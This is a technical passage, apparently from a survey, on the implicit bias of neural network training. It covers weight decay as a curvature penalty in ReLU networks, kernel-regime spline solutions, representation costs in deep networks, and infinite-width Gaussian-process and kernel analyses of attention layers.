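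An initialization that is not small still affects the weights at any finite training time. Gradient flow conserves $W_Q^\top W_Q - W_K^\top W_K$ exactly, because the two terms always change by the same amount. Independent random factors are not exactly balanced, and their initial imbalance persists throughout training.

Training can also start outside the small-initialization regime even when the entries of the product are small. Woodworth and colleagues consider $d \times k$ factors with independent random entries of standard deviation $\alpha$. The entries of the product have size about $\alpha^2\sqrt k$, but the regime depends on $\alpha^2 k$, which is larger. They completed a rank-one 10-by-10 matrix from 60 entries and saw a transition near $\alpha^2 k = 1$. Below it, gradient descent nearly minimized the nuclear norm, while above it the unobserved entries stayed at their random initial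 values. Their analysis takes $k \ge d$, whereas a head in the original base transformer has $k = 64$ and $d = 512$, so the threshold is only suggestive for attention. In their experiments on ReLU and convolutional image networks, the standard initialization lay just outside the kernel regime, where neither the kernel limit nor the small-initialization limit is exact.

Neither the small-initialization limit nor the kernel regime explains a low-rank change to a substantial $W_0$. When the initialization is very small, the trained matrix itself has low rank, and $W_0$ contributes almost nothing to it. In the kernel regime $W_0$ remains, but in matrix completion the change corrects only the observed entries, and a matrix of scattered corrections can have full rank.

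## ReLU networks: penalties on the curvature of the function

Multiplying a ReLU unit's incoming weights and bias by a positive constant and dividing its outgoing weights by the same constant leaves the network's function unchanged, just as rescaling the two factors of a linear network does. Because of this, in networks with one hidden layer, penalizing the size of the weights amounts to penalizing how much the function bends.

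### From squared weights to total curvature

Take a network with one input $x$ and one hidden layer,

$$f(x) = c + \sum_i v_i\,[w_i x - b_i]_+ ,$$

where $[\,\cdot\,]_+$ denotes the ReLU. Each unit is flat on one side of the point $b_i/w_i$ and sloped on the other, so the graph of $f$ consists of straight pieces that meet at corners. Weight decay adds a multiple of $\tfrac12\sum_i (v_i^2 + w_i^2)$ to the training error. The biases $b_i$ and $c$ carry no penalty here.

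For this architecture, the representation cost of a function is

$$R(f) = \inf\Big\{\tfrac12\sum_i (v_i^2 + w_i^2) \;:\; \text{the network computes } f\Big\}.$$

The number of units is unlimited. If producing $f$ exactly would take infinitely many units, $R(f)$ is the limit of the penalty needed to approximate $f$ ever more closely. Among the functions that fit the data, a small weight penalty favors those with the smallest $R(f)$, provided training finds the global minimum. This is true by definition and doesn't describe what such functions look like. *How do infinite width bounded norm networks look in function space?* (Savarese, Evron and colleagues, 2019) works that out for functions of a single input variable.

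Their argument starts with rescaling. Replacing $(w, b, v)$ by $(\gamma w, \gamma b, v/\gamma)$ doesn't change what a unit computes, but it changes the unit's penalty to $\tfrac12(v^2/\gamma^2 + \gamma^2 w^2)$. The smallest possible penalty is $|v||w|$, reached when the two terms are equal. We can therefore set every $|w_i|$ to 1, which makes the total penalty $\sum_i |v_i|$.

With $|w_i| = 1$, unit $i$ changes the slope of $f$ by $v_i$ at its corner. The integral $\int |f''|$ is the sum of the absolute net change in slope at each corner. It is at most $\sum_i |v_i|$, and it is smaller only when units whose $v_i$ have opposite signs share a corner.

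Straight lines need a correction. The function $f(x) = x$ never bends, yet the network has to build it from two units, as $[x]_+ - [-x]_+$, at a cost of 2. In general, the slope at the far right is the sum of $v_i$ over the units that face right, and the slope at the far left is minus the sum over those that face left. The two end slopes together therefore cannot exceed $\sum_i |v_i|$ in size, which gives a second lower bound. Savarese and colleagues prove that the larger of the two bounds is the exact cost:

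$$R(f) = \max\left(\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} |f''(x)|\,dx,\;\; |f'(-\infty) + f'(+\infty)|\right).$$

The result also covers finite networks, since a network with one more unit than data points can reach the minimum. But it depends on leaving the hidden biases out of the penalty.

### Three points and two kinds of curvature

Suppose the data are $(0,0)$, $(1,1)$ and $(2,0)$. Joining the points with straight lines gives slopes of 1 and $-1$. The slope changes by 2 at the corner and the end slopes sum to zero, so the penalty is 2. No fit has a smaller penalty, because any fit has average slope 1 between the first two points and $-1$ between the last two, so its slope must change by at least 2.

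A smooth alternative is the natural cubic spline, a curve made of cubic pieces that has no curvature at its ends. For these data it equals $\tfrac32 x - \tfrac12 x^3$ between 0 and 1, and its mirror image between 1 and 2. Its second derivative falls steadily from 0 to $-3$ at $x = 1$ and returns to 0, so $\int |f''| = 3$. Weight decay therefore penalizes the smooth curve more than the sharp corner.

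If we square the second derivative before integrating, the penalty favors the spline instead of the function with a corner. The spline has $\int (f'')^2 = 6$, the least possible for these points. Rounding the corner over a width $\varepsilon$ gives a second derivative of about $-2/\varepsilon$ there and a squared integral of about $4/\varepsilon$, which goes to infinity as $\varepsilon \to 0$.

Savarese and colleagues prove that straight-line interpolation always minimizes $R(f)$, given suitable slopes beyond the outermost points, but it need not be the only minimizer. For the points $(0,0)$, $(1,0)$, $(2,1)$ and $(3,3)$, the straight-line fit has two corners and $R(f) = 2$. The single unit $2[x - 1.5]_+$ also passes through all four points with $R(f) = 2$. So does a curve that follows the parabola $(x-1)^2$ from 1 to 2 and is straight on either side. At $x = 1.5$ the three functions equal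 0.5, 0 and 0.25. In all three, the slope rises from 0 to 2 and never decreases, and $R(f)$ does not depend on where it rises.

Minimizing $R$ can have several solutions even when the formula for $R$ is exact, and these ties also occur in training. Savarese and colleagues fitted ten points with networks of 20 and 100 units under a very small weight penalty. Both networks reached the optimal cost, 4.35, but computed visibly different functions.

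### Several inputs

With $d$ inputs, a unit bends along a hyperplane instead of at a point: a line when $d = 2$, a plane when $d = 3$. The cost should then be the total bending over all hyperplanes, but bends in different directions overlap, and one has to separate them. Ongie, Soudry and colleagues (2019), in *A Function Space View of Bounded Norm Infinite Width ReLU Nets*, do this with the Radon transform, which is also the basis of image reconstruction in medical CT scans. It replaces a function by its integrals over every hyperplane. Write $\mathrm{Rad}f(u, t)$ for the integral of $f$ over the hyperplane perpendicular to the unit vector $u$ at signed distance $t$ from the origin. Up to a constant that depends only on $d$, the cost is

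$$R(f) \;\propto\; \int\!\!\int \left|\,\partial_t^{\,d+1}\, \mathrm{Rad}f(u,t)\,\right| dt\,du .$$

The formula takes the integral of $f$ over each hyperplane, differentiates it $d+1$ times with respect to the hyperplane's position along its normal, and adds up the absolute values over all positions and directions. With one input, the hyperplane is a single point and the formula reduces to $\int |f''|$. The formula applies as written when $d$ is odd and $f$ is smooth enough, and Ongie and colleagues use a more abstract definition for the remaining cases. They also add an unpenalized linear term to the network, which removes the correction for end slopes.

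A bump of fixed height and radius $\varepsilon$ has a penalty proportional to $1/\varepsilon$, so narrow spikes have a large but finite penalty. The penalty is finite for every function whose derivatives up to order $d+1$ have finite integrals. This requirement gets stricter as the number of inputs, $d$, grows.

Ongie and colleagues also show that no kernel has a norm equal to this penalty. Training in the kernel regime minimizes a kernel norm, so its bias must differ from that of weight decay, even in the same network.

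### Training from a random start without a penalty

Jin and Montúfar give the counterpart for gradient descent without weight decay, in the kernel regime. They train a network of $n$ units on the squared error, using full-batch gradient descent with small steps. In their parametrization, the output weights start at size about $n^{-1/2}$ and the inner weights at size about 1. The gradient with respect to an inner weight contains the small output weight as a factor, so the inner weights barely move. Training all the weights therefore gives nearly the same function as training only the output weights, which amounts to fitting a random-feature model.

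The corners of a random-feature model stay where the random start put them. To change the curvature near a point $x$ by $h''(x)$, training has to adjust the output weights of the units whose corners lie near $x$. Suppose a short interval of length $dx$ contains units with inner weights $w_i$, and training changes their output weights by $\Delta_i$. The changes must satisfy $\sum_i |w_i| \Delta_i = h''(x)\,dx$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the smallest possible sum of squares is

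$$\sum_i \Delta_i^2 = \frac{(h''(x)\,dx)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2} \approx \frac{h''(x)^2}{n\,\zeta(x)}\,dx ,$$

where $\zeta(x)$ is the density of corners at $x$ multiplied by the average squared inner weight of the units with corners there. Gradient descent finds the output weights nearest the start, so it minimizes the sum of these costs. In the limit of large width, the trained function solves

$$\min_g \int \frac{\big(g''(x) - f_0''(x)\big)^2}{\zeta(x)}\,dx \quad \text{subject to} \quad g(x_j) = y_j \text{ for every } j,$$

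where $f_0$ is the function before training and the integral runs between the outermost data points, wherever $\zeta$ is positive. The straight-line adjustment of the labels is necessary because this penalty cannot detect a straight line, although the network has to build one out of units. Jin and Montúfar suggest subtracting the ordinary regression line, and they argue that training on the original labels gives approximately the same function.

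Weight decay leads to a penalty on absolute curvature because the network can place a unit wherever a corner is needed. Here the corners are fixed and few of them lie near any given point, so a sharp bend would require a few units to change a lot. Spreading the change over many units gives a smaller squared distance, which is why the penalty here is on squared curvature.

The initialization enters only through $f_0$ and $\zeta$. If the initial inner weights and biases are independent and uniform, and the range of biases is wide enough to cover the data, $\zeta$ is constant and the correction to $f_0$ is a natural cubic spline. If both are standard Gaussian variables, $\zeta(x)$ is proportional to $1/(1 + x^2)^2$, and a unit of squared curvature at $x = 2$ costs 25 times as much as at $x = 0$. Solving the minimization for the three points above, with $f_0 = 0$, gives the following functions:

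| Procedure | Output at 0.5 | Output at 1.5 | Total curvature $\int \lvert f''\rvert$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight decay, global minimum | 0.50 | 0.50 | 2 |
| Kernel regime, uniform start | 0.69 | 0.69 | 3 |
| Kernel regime, Gaussian start | 0.86 | 0.58 | 3.27 |

The Gaussian initialization puts most of the corners near zero, so it produces an asymmetric function even though the data are symmetric about $x = 1$. Jin and Montúfar also show that a suitable joint distribution of inner weights and biases can produce any positive penalty $1/\zeta$ for which $\zeta$ has a finite integral. Someone who knew in advance where the target bends could therefore choose an initialization that penalizes curvature less there.

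The same theory approximately describes training that stops early. After $t$ steps, the network is close to the function that minimizes the squared error plus the curvature penalty, where the penalty's weight is proportional to $1/t$. Early in training the function is a heavily smoothed curve, and it fits the data more closely as the weight shrinks.

For several inputs, Jin and Montúfar replace the second derivative by the Radon-transform quantity and again minimize a weighted sum of squares. When the inner weight vectors start uniformly on the unit sphere and the biases start uniformly on a wide enough interval, the solution is explicit:

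$$g(x) - f_0(x) = \sum_j \lambda_j \|x - x_j\|^3 + u \cdot x + c ,$$

with coefficients chosen to fit the data and to satisfy $\sum_j \lambda_j = 0$ and $\sum_j \lambda_j x_j = 0$. With one input this is the cubic spline again. For the three points it reads $\tfrac32 - \tfrac14\left(|x|^3 - 2|x-1|^3 + |x-2|^3\right)$.

A low-rank change to the inner weights would alter $\zeta$. Suppose we add a rank-one matrix $uv^\top$, chosen without the labels, to the random inner weights before training, and then train only the output weights. Each unit's weight vector shifts along $v$, so more of the hyperplanes lie nearly perpendicular to $v$ and the penalty on bending along $v$ falls. The problem still has an exact kernel norm, computed from the shifted weights. But $\zeta$ depends on the labels if training produces $uv^\top$.

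### When the corners move

Williams, Trager and colleagues (2019), in *Gradient Dynamics of Shallow Univariate ReLU Networks*, study both kinds of training in networks with one input. They show that gradient flow keeps the quantity

$$\delta_i = v_i^2 - w_i^2 - b_i^2$$

constant for each unit, much as it conserves the imbalance between query and key weights. If $\delta_i$ is very negative, the inner weights are much larger than the output weight, and mostly the output weight changes. The unit's corner stays put, and the network is in the kernel regime. If $\delta_i$ is very positive, the corner moves readily.

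In the second case, corners gather at data points where the current error is large and has the opposite sign from a weighted average of the errors nearby. The network then approaches a piecewise linear function with its corners at the data. Williams and colleagues fitted samples of a sine wave at several values of $\delta$, and the fit changed from a smooth curve to one with corners clustered at the data points. In another experiment, they trained only the output weights on ten points from a square wave, and the fit converged to a cubic spline as the width grew.

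Williams and colleagues connect $\int |f''|$ to gradient flow only when the training objective contains an explicit penalty. For unpenalized training, they describe how the corners move depending on the errors at each moment, but they do not prove that training with mobile corners minimizes the integral.

A single ReLU unit shows why a formula may not exist. Let $f(x) = [w_1x_1 + w_2x_2]_+$, trained by gradient flow on half the squared error from $w = (0.2, 0.6)$. The first dataset has inputs $(1, 0)$ and $(-1, 1)$ with targets 1 and 0. The second replaces $(-1, 1)$ with $(-3, 3)$ and keeps the same targets. The weights fit each dataset if and only if $w_1 = 1$ and $w_2 \le 1$, so the same functions fit both.

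Training nevertheless reaches $(1, 0.531)$ on the first dataset and $(1, 0.445)$ on the second. Initially $w_2$ exceeds $w_1$, so the unit responds to the second input, and the error on that input lowers $w_2$. Once $w_1$ overtakes $w_2$, the unit outputs zero on that input, so its gradient vanishes and $w_2$ stops moving. The longer input lowers $w_2$ faster before this happens. A linear model would end at the same weights on both datasets, because rescaling an input with target zero changes neither the set of weights that fit the data nor the directions in which the weights can move.

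No functional with a unique minimum on this set of fits can predict both results. In *Implicit Regularization in ReLU Networks with the Square Loss* (2021), Vardi and Shamir prove the stronger result that no explicit function of the weights characterizes the implicit bias under squared loss, even for a single ReLU neuron. They prove a similar result for networks with one hidden layer, apart from the balance between layers, which gradient flow conserves.

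Their theorem rules out exact characterizations but not approximate ones. Gradient flow on a single neuron never increases the distance between the current weights and any weights that fit the data. A run that starts near zero therefore ends with weights whose norm is at most about twice the smallest norm of any weights that fit the data. The theorem is also consistent with the results of Jin and Montúfar, because the single-neuron example depends on a unit switching on or off at a data point, and in the kernel regime the weights move so little that almost no unit does this.

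### Deeper networks

Weight decay on a deeper ReLU network also has a representation cost, but its geometry is different. Ongie and Parhi (2026), in *Representation Costs in Data Science*, define it for networks with $L$ layers of weights as

$$R_L(f) = \inf \frac1L \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \|W_\ell\|_F^2 ,$$

where the infimum runs over all networks that compute $f$, at any width, and again includes limits of approximations. The network with one hidden layer has $L = 2$.

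To multiply a function by $\alpha$, one can multiply every weight matrix by $|\alpha|^{1/L}$ and adjust the biases and the final sign. This multiplies $R_L$ by $|\alpha|^{2/L}$. To add two functions, one can run their networks side by side and sum the outputs, so $R_L(f+g) \le R_L(f) + R_L(g)$. Ongie and Parhi deduce that $R_L^{L/2}$, which scales in proportion to the function, is a quasi-norm if one ignores additive constants. This means that its value for a sum of functions can exceed the sum of its values for each function, but only by a constant factor.

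For $L > 2$, with at least two inputs and two outputs, they prove that the unit ball is not convex: averaging two functions of cost 1 can give a function that costs more than 1. For example, let $f(x) = ([x_1]_+, 0)$ and $g(x) = (0, [x_2]_+)$. Each needs a single path through the network with all its weights equal to 1, so each has cost 1. Where both inputs are positive, the average of $f$ and $g$ has a Jacobian (its matrix of derivatives) with two singular values of one half. A bound of Ongie and Parhi, which relates the cost to the product of these singular values, then gives

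$$R_L\!\left(\tfrac12 f + \tfrac12 g\right) \ge 2^{\,1 - 2/L} .$$

The right-hand side is 1 for $L = 2$, about 1.41 for $L = 4$, and close to 2 for very deep networks. In deep networks, weight decay therefore puts an extra penalty on functions that vary in two independent directions at once. This is a nonlinear version of the bias toward low rank in deep linear networks.

Ongie and Parhi present the nonconvex ball as a mathematical justification for Razin and Cohen's suggestion that norms may not explain the bias of deep networks, but it supports that suggestion only partly. In Razin and Cohen's matrix-completion problem, every quasi-norm grows without bound, as every norm does, so a quasi-norm would not predict the result of unpenalized training there either. Ongie and Parhi assume explicit weight decay and a global minimum, and they leave open whether some ordinary norm is equivalent to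 their quasi-norm up to constant factors. They also give no formula as concrete as $\int |f''|$ for the penalty on a deep function.

Depth enlarges the set of functions with a finite penalty. The pyramid $\max(0, 1 - |x_1| - |x_2|)$ has an infinite penalty in a network with one hidden layer, but a network with two hidden layers can compute it with finite weights. It is unknown whether each further layer adds new functions.

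Nakhleh and Nowak (2026), in *Deep Neural Variation Spaces*, define a complexity measure that is a norm at every depth. They start with a bounded set of affine functions. At each layer they apply the activation to the functions built so far and allow combinations $\sum_k v_k\, \sigma(f_k)$ with $\sum_k |v_k| \le 1$, and their limits. The norm of a function is the smallest factor by which the final set must be scaled to contain it. The set is convex by construction, so the norm of an average of two functions is at most the larger of their norms.

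With this norm, depth adds little in one dimension. Nakhleh and Nowak prove that for ReLU networks with a single input, the deep unit ball fits inside a fixed multiple of the shallow one, whatever the depth. This is consistent with the standard example in which a network doubles the number of teeth in a sawtooth at every layer by folding an interval in half, because each fold halves the height and the network needs larger weights to restore it. The layer-by-layer bound on the $v_k$ penalizes this amplification in full, whereas $R_L$ averages the penalty over the layers, so how much depth helps depends on the penalty on the weights.

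### Attention heads as units

An attention layer is a sum over heads, just as a hidden layer is a sum over units. Up to the usual scaling of the scores, the layer computes

$$\sum_h \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(X A_h X^\top\right) X V_h ,$$

where $A_h$ is the key-query matrix of head $h$ and $V_h$ is the product of its value and output weights. The matrix $V_h$ enters linearly, like an output weight, while $A_h$ determines the shape of the feature, like an inner weight and bias.

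The rescaling step fails, however, because softmax is not homogeneous. Suppose a token's attention scores for two tokens are 0 and 1, and the values of those two tokens are also 0 and 1. Softmax puts weight 0.73 on the second token, so the head outputs 0.73. If we double $A_h$ and halve $V_h$, the weight rises to 0.88 and the output falls to 0.44. The same operation would leave a ReLU unit unchanged. We can still rescale the query and key weights against each other without changing $A_h$, which is why weight decay on attention leads to a nuclear norm, but we cannot rescale $A_h$ against $V_h$ without changing the function. The penalty on a head therefore does not reduce to a single product of sizes.

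Nakhleh and Nowak avoid this problem for ordinary activations that are not homogeneous, such as the smooth GELU common in transformers. They replace $\sigma(t)$ with $\sigma(st)/s$ for every scale $s > 0$ and treat each scale as a separate feature with its own shape. The penalty on an unnormalized feature $\sigma(st)$ is then at most $s$, roughly its steepest slope. One could try the same with attention heads, penalizing sharper attention more. But their theorems cover only fully connected networks, and softmax acts on a whole row of scores instead of one number at a time.

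Even with such a norm, the second half of the ReLU argument would be missing. Each ReLU unit creates a corner in the function, so the second derivative shows where the units are and how much each one contributes. Attention heads create no corners, so without some other operation that recovers them from the function, the penalty remains a minimization over weights and is not expressed directly in terms of the function.

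Homogeneity matters less for whether training reaches a global minimum at all. *On the global convergence of gradient flow for wide shallow models* (Petit, Poon and Peyré, 2026) treats each head as one unit in a model with infinitely many, and follows the distribution of $(A_h, V_h)$ under gradient flow. Under technical conditions, and with an initialization that covers the whole weight space, if this distribution and the average squared size of the weights both converge, the limit is a global minimum. If the limit did not minimize the training loss, there would be a region of head weights in which $V_h$ keeps growing. The initialization puts some heads in that region, and their growth would contradict the assumed convergence.

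The result concerns fitting the data without weight decay, and it does not identify which of the many perfect fits training selects. Petit and colleagues also train $A_h$ directly, because separate query and key matrices need not satisfy their growth conditions. In a real head, the key-query matrix has limited rank. The original base transformer also has only eight heads per layer, so the limit of infinitely many heads is a loose approximation.

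The squared-curvature theorem is easier to extend to attention because its first step does not require homogeneity. If every $A_h$ keeps its random value and training changes only $V_h$, the layer is a random-feature model, and the distribution of the random $A_h$ determines its kernel. A low-rank change to $A_h$ during training would change the features, as moving the corners does in a ReLU network.

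## Infinitely wide attention: the kernel answer

In a suitable infinite-size limit, training an attention network amounts to kernel regression, even when we train the key-query matrices along with the other weights. This gives an exact function-space characterization of attention, with a functional $R$ that we can write down before seeing any labels. However, the network cannot learn features in this limit.

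### Random attention as a Gaussian process

A *Gaussian process* is a random function whose values at any finite set of inputs have a joint Gaussian distribution. If its mean is zero, its kernel $\kappa(X, X') = \mathbb{E}[f(X) f(X')]$ determines its distribution. Wide fully connected networks with random weights approach Gaussian processes because each output sums the contributions of many units, and such sums tend to be Gaussian.

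That argument fails for a single attention head. The number of attention scores depends on the number of tokens, so widening the head does not average over more attention patterns. Suppose a head puts weight $p$ on one token and $1 - p$ on another, and the two values are independent standard Gaussians. For a given $p$, the output is Gaussian with variance $p^2 + (1-p)^2$, which lies between 0.5 and 1. But $p$ is random, and all the head's output coordinates share it. The output is therefore a mixture of Gaussians with different variances, however wide the head is.

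*Infinite attention* (Hron, Bahri and colleagues, 2020) proves that the mixture disappears when the number of heads goes to infinity along with the widths of the layers and of the keys and queries. Each head has its own random attention pattern, and the layer's output averages over all of them. In the paper's simulations with 1,000 dimensions, the output is visibly non-Gaussian with one head and close to Gaussian with 100.

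The limit also depends on how the network scales its scores. Each score is the dot product of a query and a key with $d_k$ entries each, so at random initialization it is a sum of $d_k$ mean-zero terms and has typical size $\sqrt{d_k}$. Dividing by $\sqrt{d_k}$, as ordinary transformers do, leaves random scores of order one. Dividing by $d_k$ makes the scores go to zero in the limit, so softmax gives every token the same weight. In the two-token example with perpendicular token vectors, if dividing by $\sqrt{d_k}$ gives scores of variance one, the output variance averages about 0.64 over heads. Dividing by $d_k$ lowers it to 0.5, because every head then weights the two tokens equally.

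*Quantitative Gaussian-Process limits of Tensor Programs* (2026) uses $1/d_k$-type scaling, which gives the scores deterministic limits, so the output becomes Gaussian even without infinitely many heads. Initializing the query and key weights to the same values avoids plain averaging by making similar tokens attend to each other. But no fixed set of attention weights can reproduce the kernel of a convolutional layer, as Hron and colleagues show, while random patterns can because different heads can attend to different neighbors.

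*Infinite-Width Limit of a Single Attention Layer* (2025) notes that practical transformers use the $1/\sqrt{d_k}$ scaling with finitely many heads, rather than the infinite number assumed in the limit, so their attention outputs are often non-Gaussian.

For the $1/\sqrt{d_k}$ scaling, let $\tilde\kappa_{ij}(X, X')$ be the kernel of the earlier layers, which measures the similarity of token $i$ in $X$ and token $j$ in $X'$. Let $A(X)$ be one head's random attention matrix. The kernel of the attention layer is

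$$\kappa_{ab}(X, X') = \sum_{i,j} \tilde\kappa_{ij}(X, X')\; \mathbb{E}\big[A_{ai}(X)\, A_{bj}(X')\big].$$

Two sequences are similar under this kernel if random heads tend to attend to similar tokens in both.

### From the random start to the trained function

Hron and colleagues also derive the tangent kernel, which describes training. The expectation above has no closed form for softmax, so they replace softmax with the identity and use the raw scores as attention weights. The kernel becomes $\kappa_{ab} = \tilde\kappa_{ab} \sum_{ij} \tilde\kappa_{ij}^2$. If $\tilde\Theta$ is the tangent kernel of the earlier layers, the new tangent kernel is

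$$\Theta_{ab} = 4\kappa_{ab} + \sum_{i,j} \tilde\kappa_{ij}\left(2\tilde\kappa_{ab}\tilde\Theta_{ij} + \tilde\Theta_{ab}\tilde\kappa_{ij}\right).$$

The query, key, value and output weights each contribute one $\kappa_{ab}$ to the first term. With softmax, the $1/d_k$ scaling and matched query and key weights, only the value and output weights contribute, so the coefficient is 2 instead of 4. Training the key-query matrix therefore has no effect on the function in that limit.

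In the infinite limit the tangent kernel stays at its initial value during training, so the network is in the kernel regime. Gradient flow on the squared error then makes the smallest correction to the initial function $f_0$, in the kernel norm, that fits the labels:

$$f(X) = f_0(X) + \sum_\nu \alpha_\nu\, \Theta(X, X_\nu),$$

where the sum runs over the training examples and the coefficients $\alpha_\nu$ make $f$ fit every label. The random weights matter only through $f_0$, which is a draw from the Gaussian process, and through their distribution, which determines $\Theta$. If only the output weights train, $\kappa$ replaces $\Theta$.

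The kernel answer works because each head's key-query matrix changes little during training, and it does not require that change to have low rank. As the number of heads grows, each head's attention pattern moves less, and the trained function differs from $f_0$ because many tiny changes add up. In a single layer that reads its output from one query token $x_q$, the gradient for a head's key-query matrix on one example is the outer product of $x_q$ and a combination of the token vectors. The change after training on $N$ examples therefore has rank at most $N$, but this bound is useless once $N$ exceeds the token dimension.

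Hron and colleagues used such kernels directly as predictors. On CIFAR-10 image classification, a kernel for a convolutional network with one attention layer reached 80.7% accuracy, compared with 77.9% when average pooling replaced attention. On IMDb film reviews, attention raised accuracy only from 85.8% to 86.1%, while the best system of the time reached 97.4%. These experiments don't test whether a trained transformer computes the same function as its kernel.

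### Which functions training learns first

The eigenfunctions of a kernel give a more concrete picture of its norm. A function $\varphi_i$ is an *eigenfunction* with *eigenvalue* $\lambda_i$ if

$$\mathbb{E}_{X'}\big[\Theta(X, X')\,\varphi_i(X')\big] = \lambda_i\, \varphi_i(X),$$

where $X'$ follows the distribution of the inputs. If a function is a sum $\sum_i c_i \varphi_i$, its squared kernel norm is $\sum_i c_i^2/\lambda_i$, so components with small eigenvalues are expensive. Training also learns them slowly. With unlimited data, the error along $\varphi_i$ shrinks in proportion to $e^{-\lambda_i t}$. By time 3, a component with eigenvalue 1 has lost 95% of its error and one with eigenvalue 0.01 has lost only 3%.

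Finite networks follow this order at first. Bowman and Montúfar (2022), in *Spectral Bias Outside the Training Set for Deep Networks*, compare the error $r_t$ of a finite network, trained on finitely many samples, with the ideal error $r_t^{\text{ideal}}$ of the infinite one. Until a chosen stopping time $\tau$, with high probability,

$$\|r_t - r_t^{\text{ideal}}\|^2 \le t^2 \varepsilon,$$

provided the width is at least of order $\tau^4/\varepsilon^2$ and the number of samples at least of order $\tau^2/\varepsilon^2$, up to logarithmic factors. The norm averages over all inputs and not just the training set. Because $\varepsilon$ enters both conditions in the same way, the width only has to grow in proportion to the number of samples for a fixed stopping time.

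Learning is harder to guarantee for components with small eigenvalues. To learn every eigenfunction down to eigenvalue $\lambda_k$ within a fixed accuracy, Bowman and Montúfar's theorem requires a stopping time of order $1/\lambda_k$, a width of order $\lambda_k^{-8}$ and $\lambda_k^{-6}$ samples. Halving $\lambda_k$ raises the sufficient width 256-fold and the sufficient number of samples 64-fold. The theorem covers fully connected, convolutional and residual layers with smooth activations, but not attention. It also does not cover the later part of training, when the kernel can adapt to the target.

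### Symmetry between positions

For attention, the remaining task is to find the eigenfunctions. Lavie, Gur-Ari and Ringel (2024), in *Towards Understanding Inductive Bias in Transformers*, do this for a simplified transformer block. It has an embedding with a learned vector for each position, one multi-head attention layer, a small network with one hidden layer, and a linear readout. It has no residual connections or layer normalization. The block predicts the next token from $T$ context tokens and a final token.

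They train with weight decay and noise in the gradients, adjusted so that training without data would leave the distribution of the weights as it was at the start. In the infinite limit, the average trained function is

$$\mathbb{E} f(X) \approx \sum_i \frac{\lambda_i}{\lambda_i + \sigma^2/N}\; g_i\, \varphi_i(X),$$

where $g_i$ is the target's coefficient on $\varphi_i$, $\sigma^2$ is the noise level and $N$ is the number of examples. Here the $\lambda_i$ are the eigenvalues of the Gaussian-process kernel $\kappa$, though Lavie and colleagues expect similar results for the tangent kernel. The network learns half of a component when $N = \sigma^2/\lambda_i$.

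The same weights apply at every position, and the initial position vectors are independent draws from the same distribution. So applying the same permutation to the context tokens of two inputs leaves their kernel value unchanged. If these permutations also leave the data distribution unchanged, then permuting the inputs of an eigenfunction gives an eigenfunction with the same eigenvalue. The eigenvalues of the normalized kernel sum to 1, so if $D$ of these functions are linearly independent, their shared eigenvalue is at most $1/D$.

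The target $x_1 + \dots + x_T$, where $x_a = 1$ if the token at position $a$ is a particular word and $x_a = 0$ otherwise, counts that word in the context. Permutations do not change this sum, so its family has one member. A second target is the count in the first half of the context minus the count in the second half. Permutations turn it into other sums $\sum_a c_a x_a$ whose coefficients add up to zero, and these form a family of dimension $T - 1$. With $T = 100$ and $\sigma^2 = 1$, the eigenvalue of the second target is at most $1/99$, so the network can learn at most 9% of it from 10 examples, 50% from 99 and 91% from 990.

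More generally, Lavie and colleagues sort the functions into families indexed by $k$, of dimension

$$\binom{T}{k} - \binom{T}{k-1},$$

which grows like $T^k$. The count has $k = 0$ and the difference between the halves has $k = 1$. Some order-dependent functions of pairs of tokens have $k = 2$, and for $T = 100$ their family has dimension 4,850. The number of examples needed grows at least like $\sigma^2 T^k$.

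This is only a lower limit, and a symmetric target can still have a small eigenvalue for other reasons. But the limit explains why an infinitely wide block trained on too little data responds to the word wherever it occurs, even when the target is $x_1$, the word's presence at the first position. That target is the average of all the $x_a$ plus a remainder whose coefficients add up to zero, and the block can learn the average long before the remainder.

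With linear attention the kernel is simple enough to show where this comes from. If the final tokens of $X$ and $Y$ differ, the kernel is zero. If they match, it is approximately proportional to

$$\frac{1}{T^2} \sum_{a,b} \left(m_{ab} + \delta_{ab}\right)^2,$$

where $m_{ab}$ is 1 if token $a$ of $X$ equals token $b$ of $Y$ and 0 otherwise, and $\delta_{ab}$ is 1 if $a = b$ and 0 otherwise. A match between different positions adds 1 to the sum and a match at the same position adds 3. There are about $T^2$ pairs of positions but only $T$ pairs with $a = b$, so in long contexts almost all the similarity comes from shared words regardless of their order.

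### Learning curves and WikiText

Lavie and colleagues tested the theory on artificial sequences with a two-word vocabulary. Odd and even positions have different probabilities of producing the first of the two words, and these probabilities are redrawn for each sequence. The network estimates the probability of the next word. The distribution is symmetric only under permutations within the odd positions and within the even ones, but this still reduces most of the eigenvalue problem to two 3-by-3 matrices.

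For linear attention, two of the relevant eigenvalues fall as $1/T$, where $T$ is the context length, so the theory predicts that the number of examples must grow in proportion to $T$. The predicted learning curves agreed with exact Gaussian-process calculations, even when training used word probabilities from a range about 0.03 wide and testing used the full range from 0 to 1. A finite network with linear attention and a nonlinear hidden layer, trained on 8,000 sequences by stochastic gradient descent, also gave outputs close to the kernel predictions.

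Softmax attention did better. Its measured eigenvalues did not fall with $T$ for symmetric functions, and they fell like $1/T$ for order-dependent linear functions, the slowest decline that the symmetry allows. The number of examples it needs on this task therefore does not grow with the context length. A fully connected network needs a number proportional to $T$, because its kernel gives all $T$ linear functions, including the sum, the same eigenvalue.

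Natural language depends on word order, so Lavie and colleagues checked how far WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia text, departs from the symmetry. They split each word's occurrences across positions into frequencies and computed the correlations between words at each frequency. Exact symmetry would make the correlation matrices equal at all nonzero frequencies. The matrices at nonzero frequencies were similar to each other and unlike the one at frequency zero.

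I would consider that agreement weak evidence on its own. A word's correlation with itself at the same position adds the same term at every frequency, so word counts alone produce part of the agreement.

The test also covers only linear features of the context. Copying an earlier word is linear, but an induction head depends on pairs of tokens, because it finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies what followed it. The architecture of real transformers can also break the symmetry, for example with position vectors that make neighboring positions similar.

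### What random-feature attention can learn

Fu, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *What Can a Single Attention Layer Learn?*, keep the random key-query matrices fixed and train only the value vectors. Their layer has a query token $x_0$ and $T$ other tokens, uses ReLU instead of softmax, and has no position vectors. It can approximate targets of the form

$$f_*(X) = \frac1T \sum_{i=1}^T F(x_0, x_i)$$

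for smooth enough $F$. With about $d^2 N$ heads for token dimension $d$, the expected loss exceeds that of the best such target by at most order $\sqrt{B(f_*)/N}$, up to logarithmic factors. The complexity $B(f_*)$ weights the degree-$k$ terms of $F$ by about $4^k$, so high-degree interactions are expensive, but it does not depend on the number of tokens.

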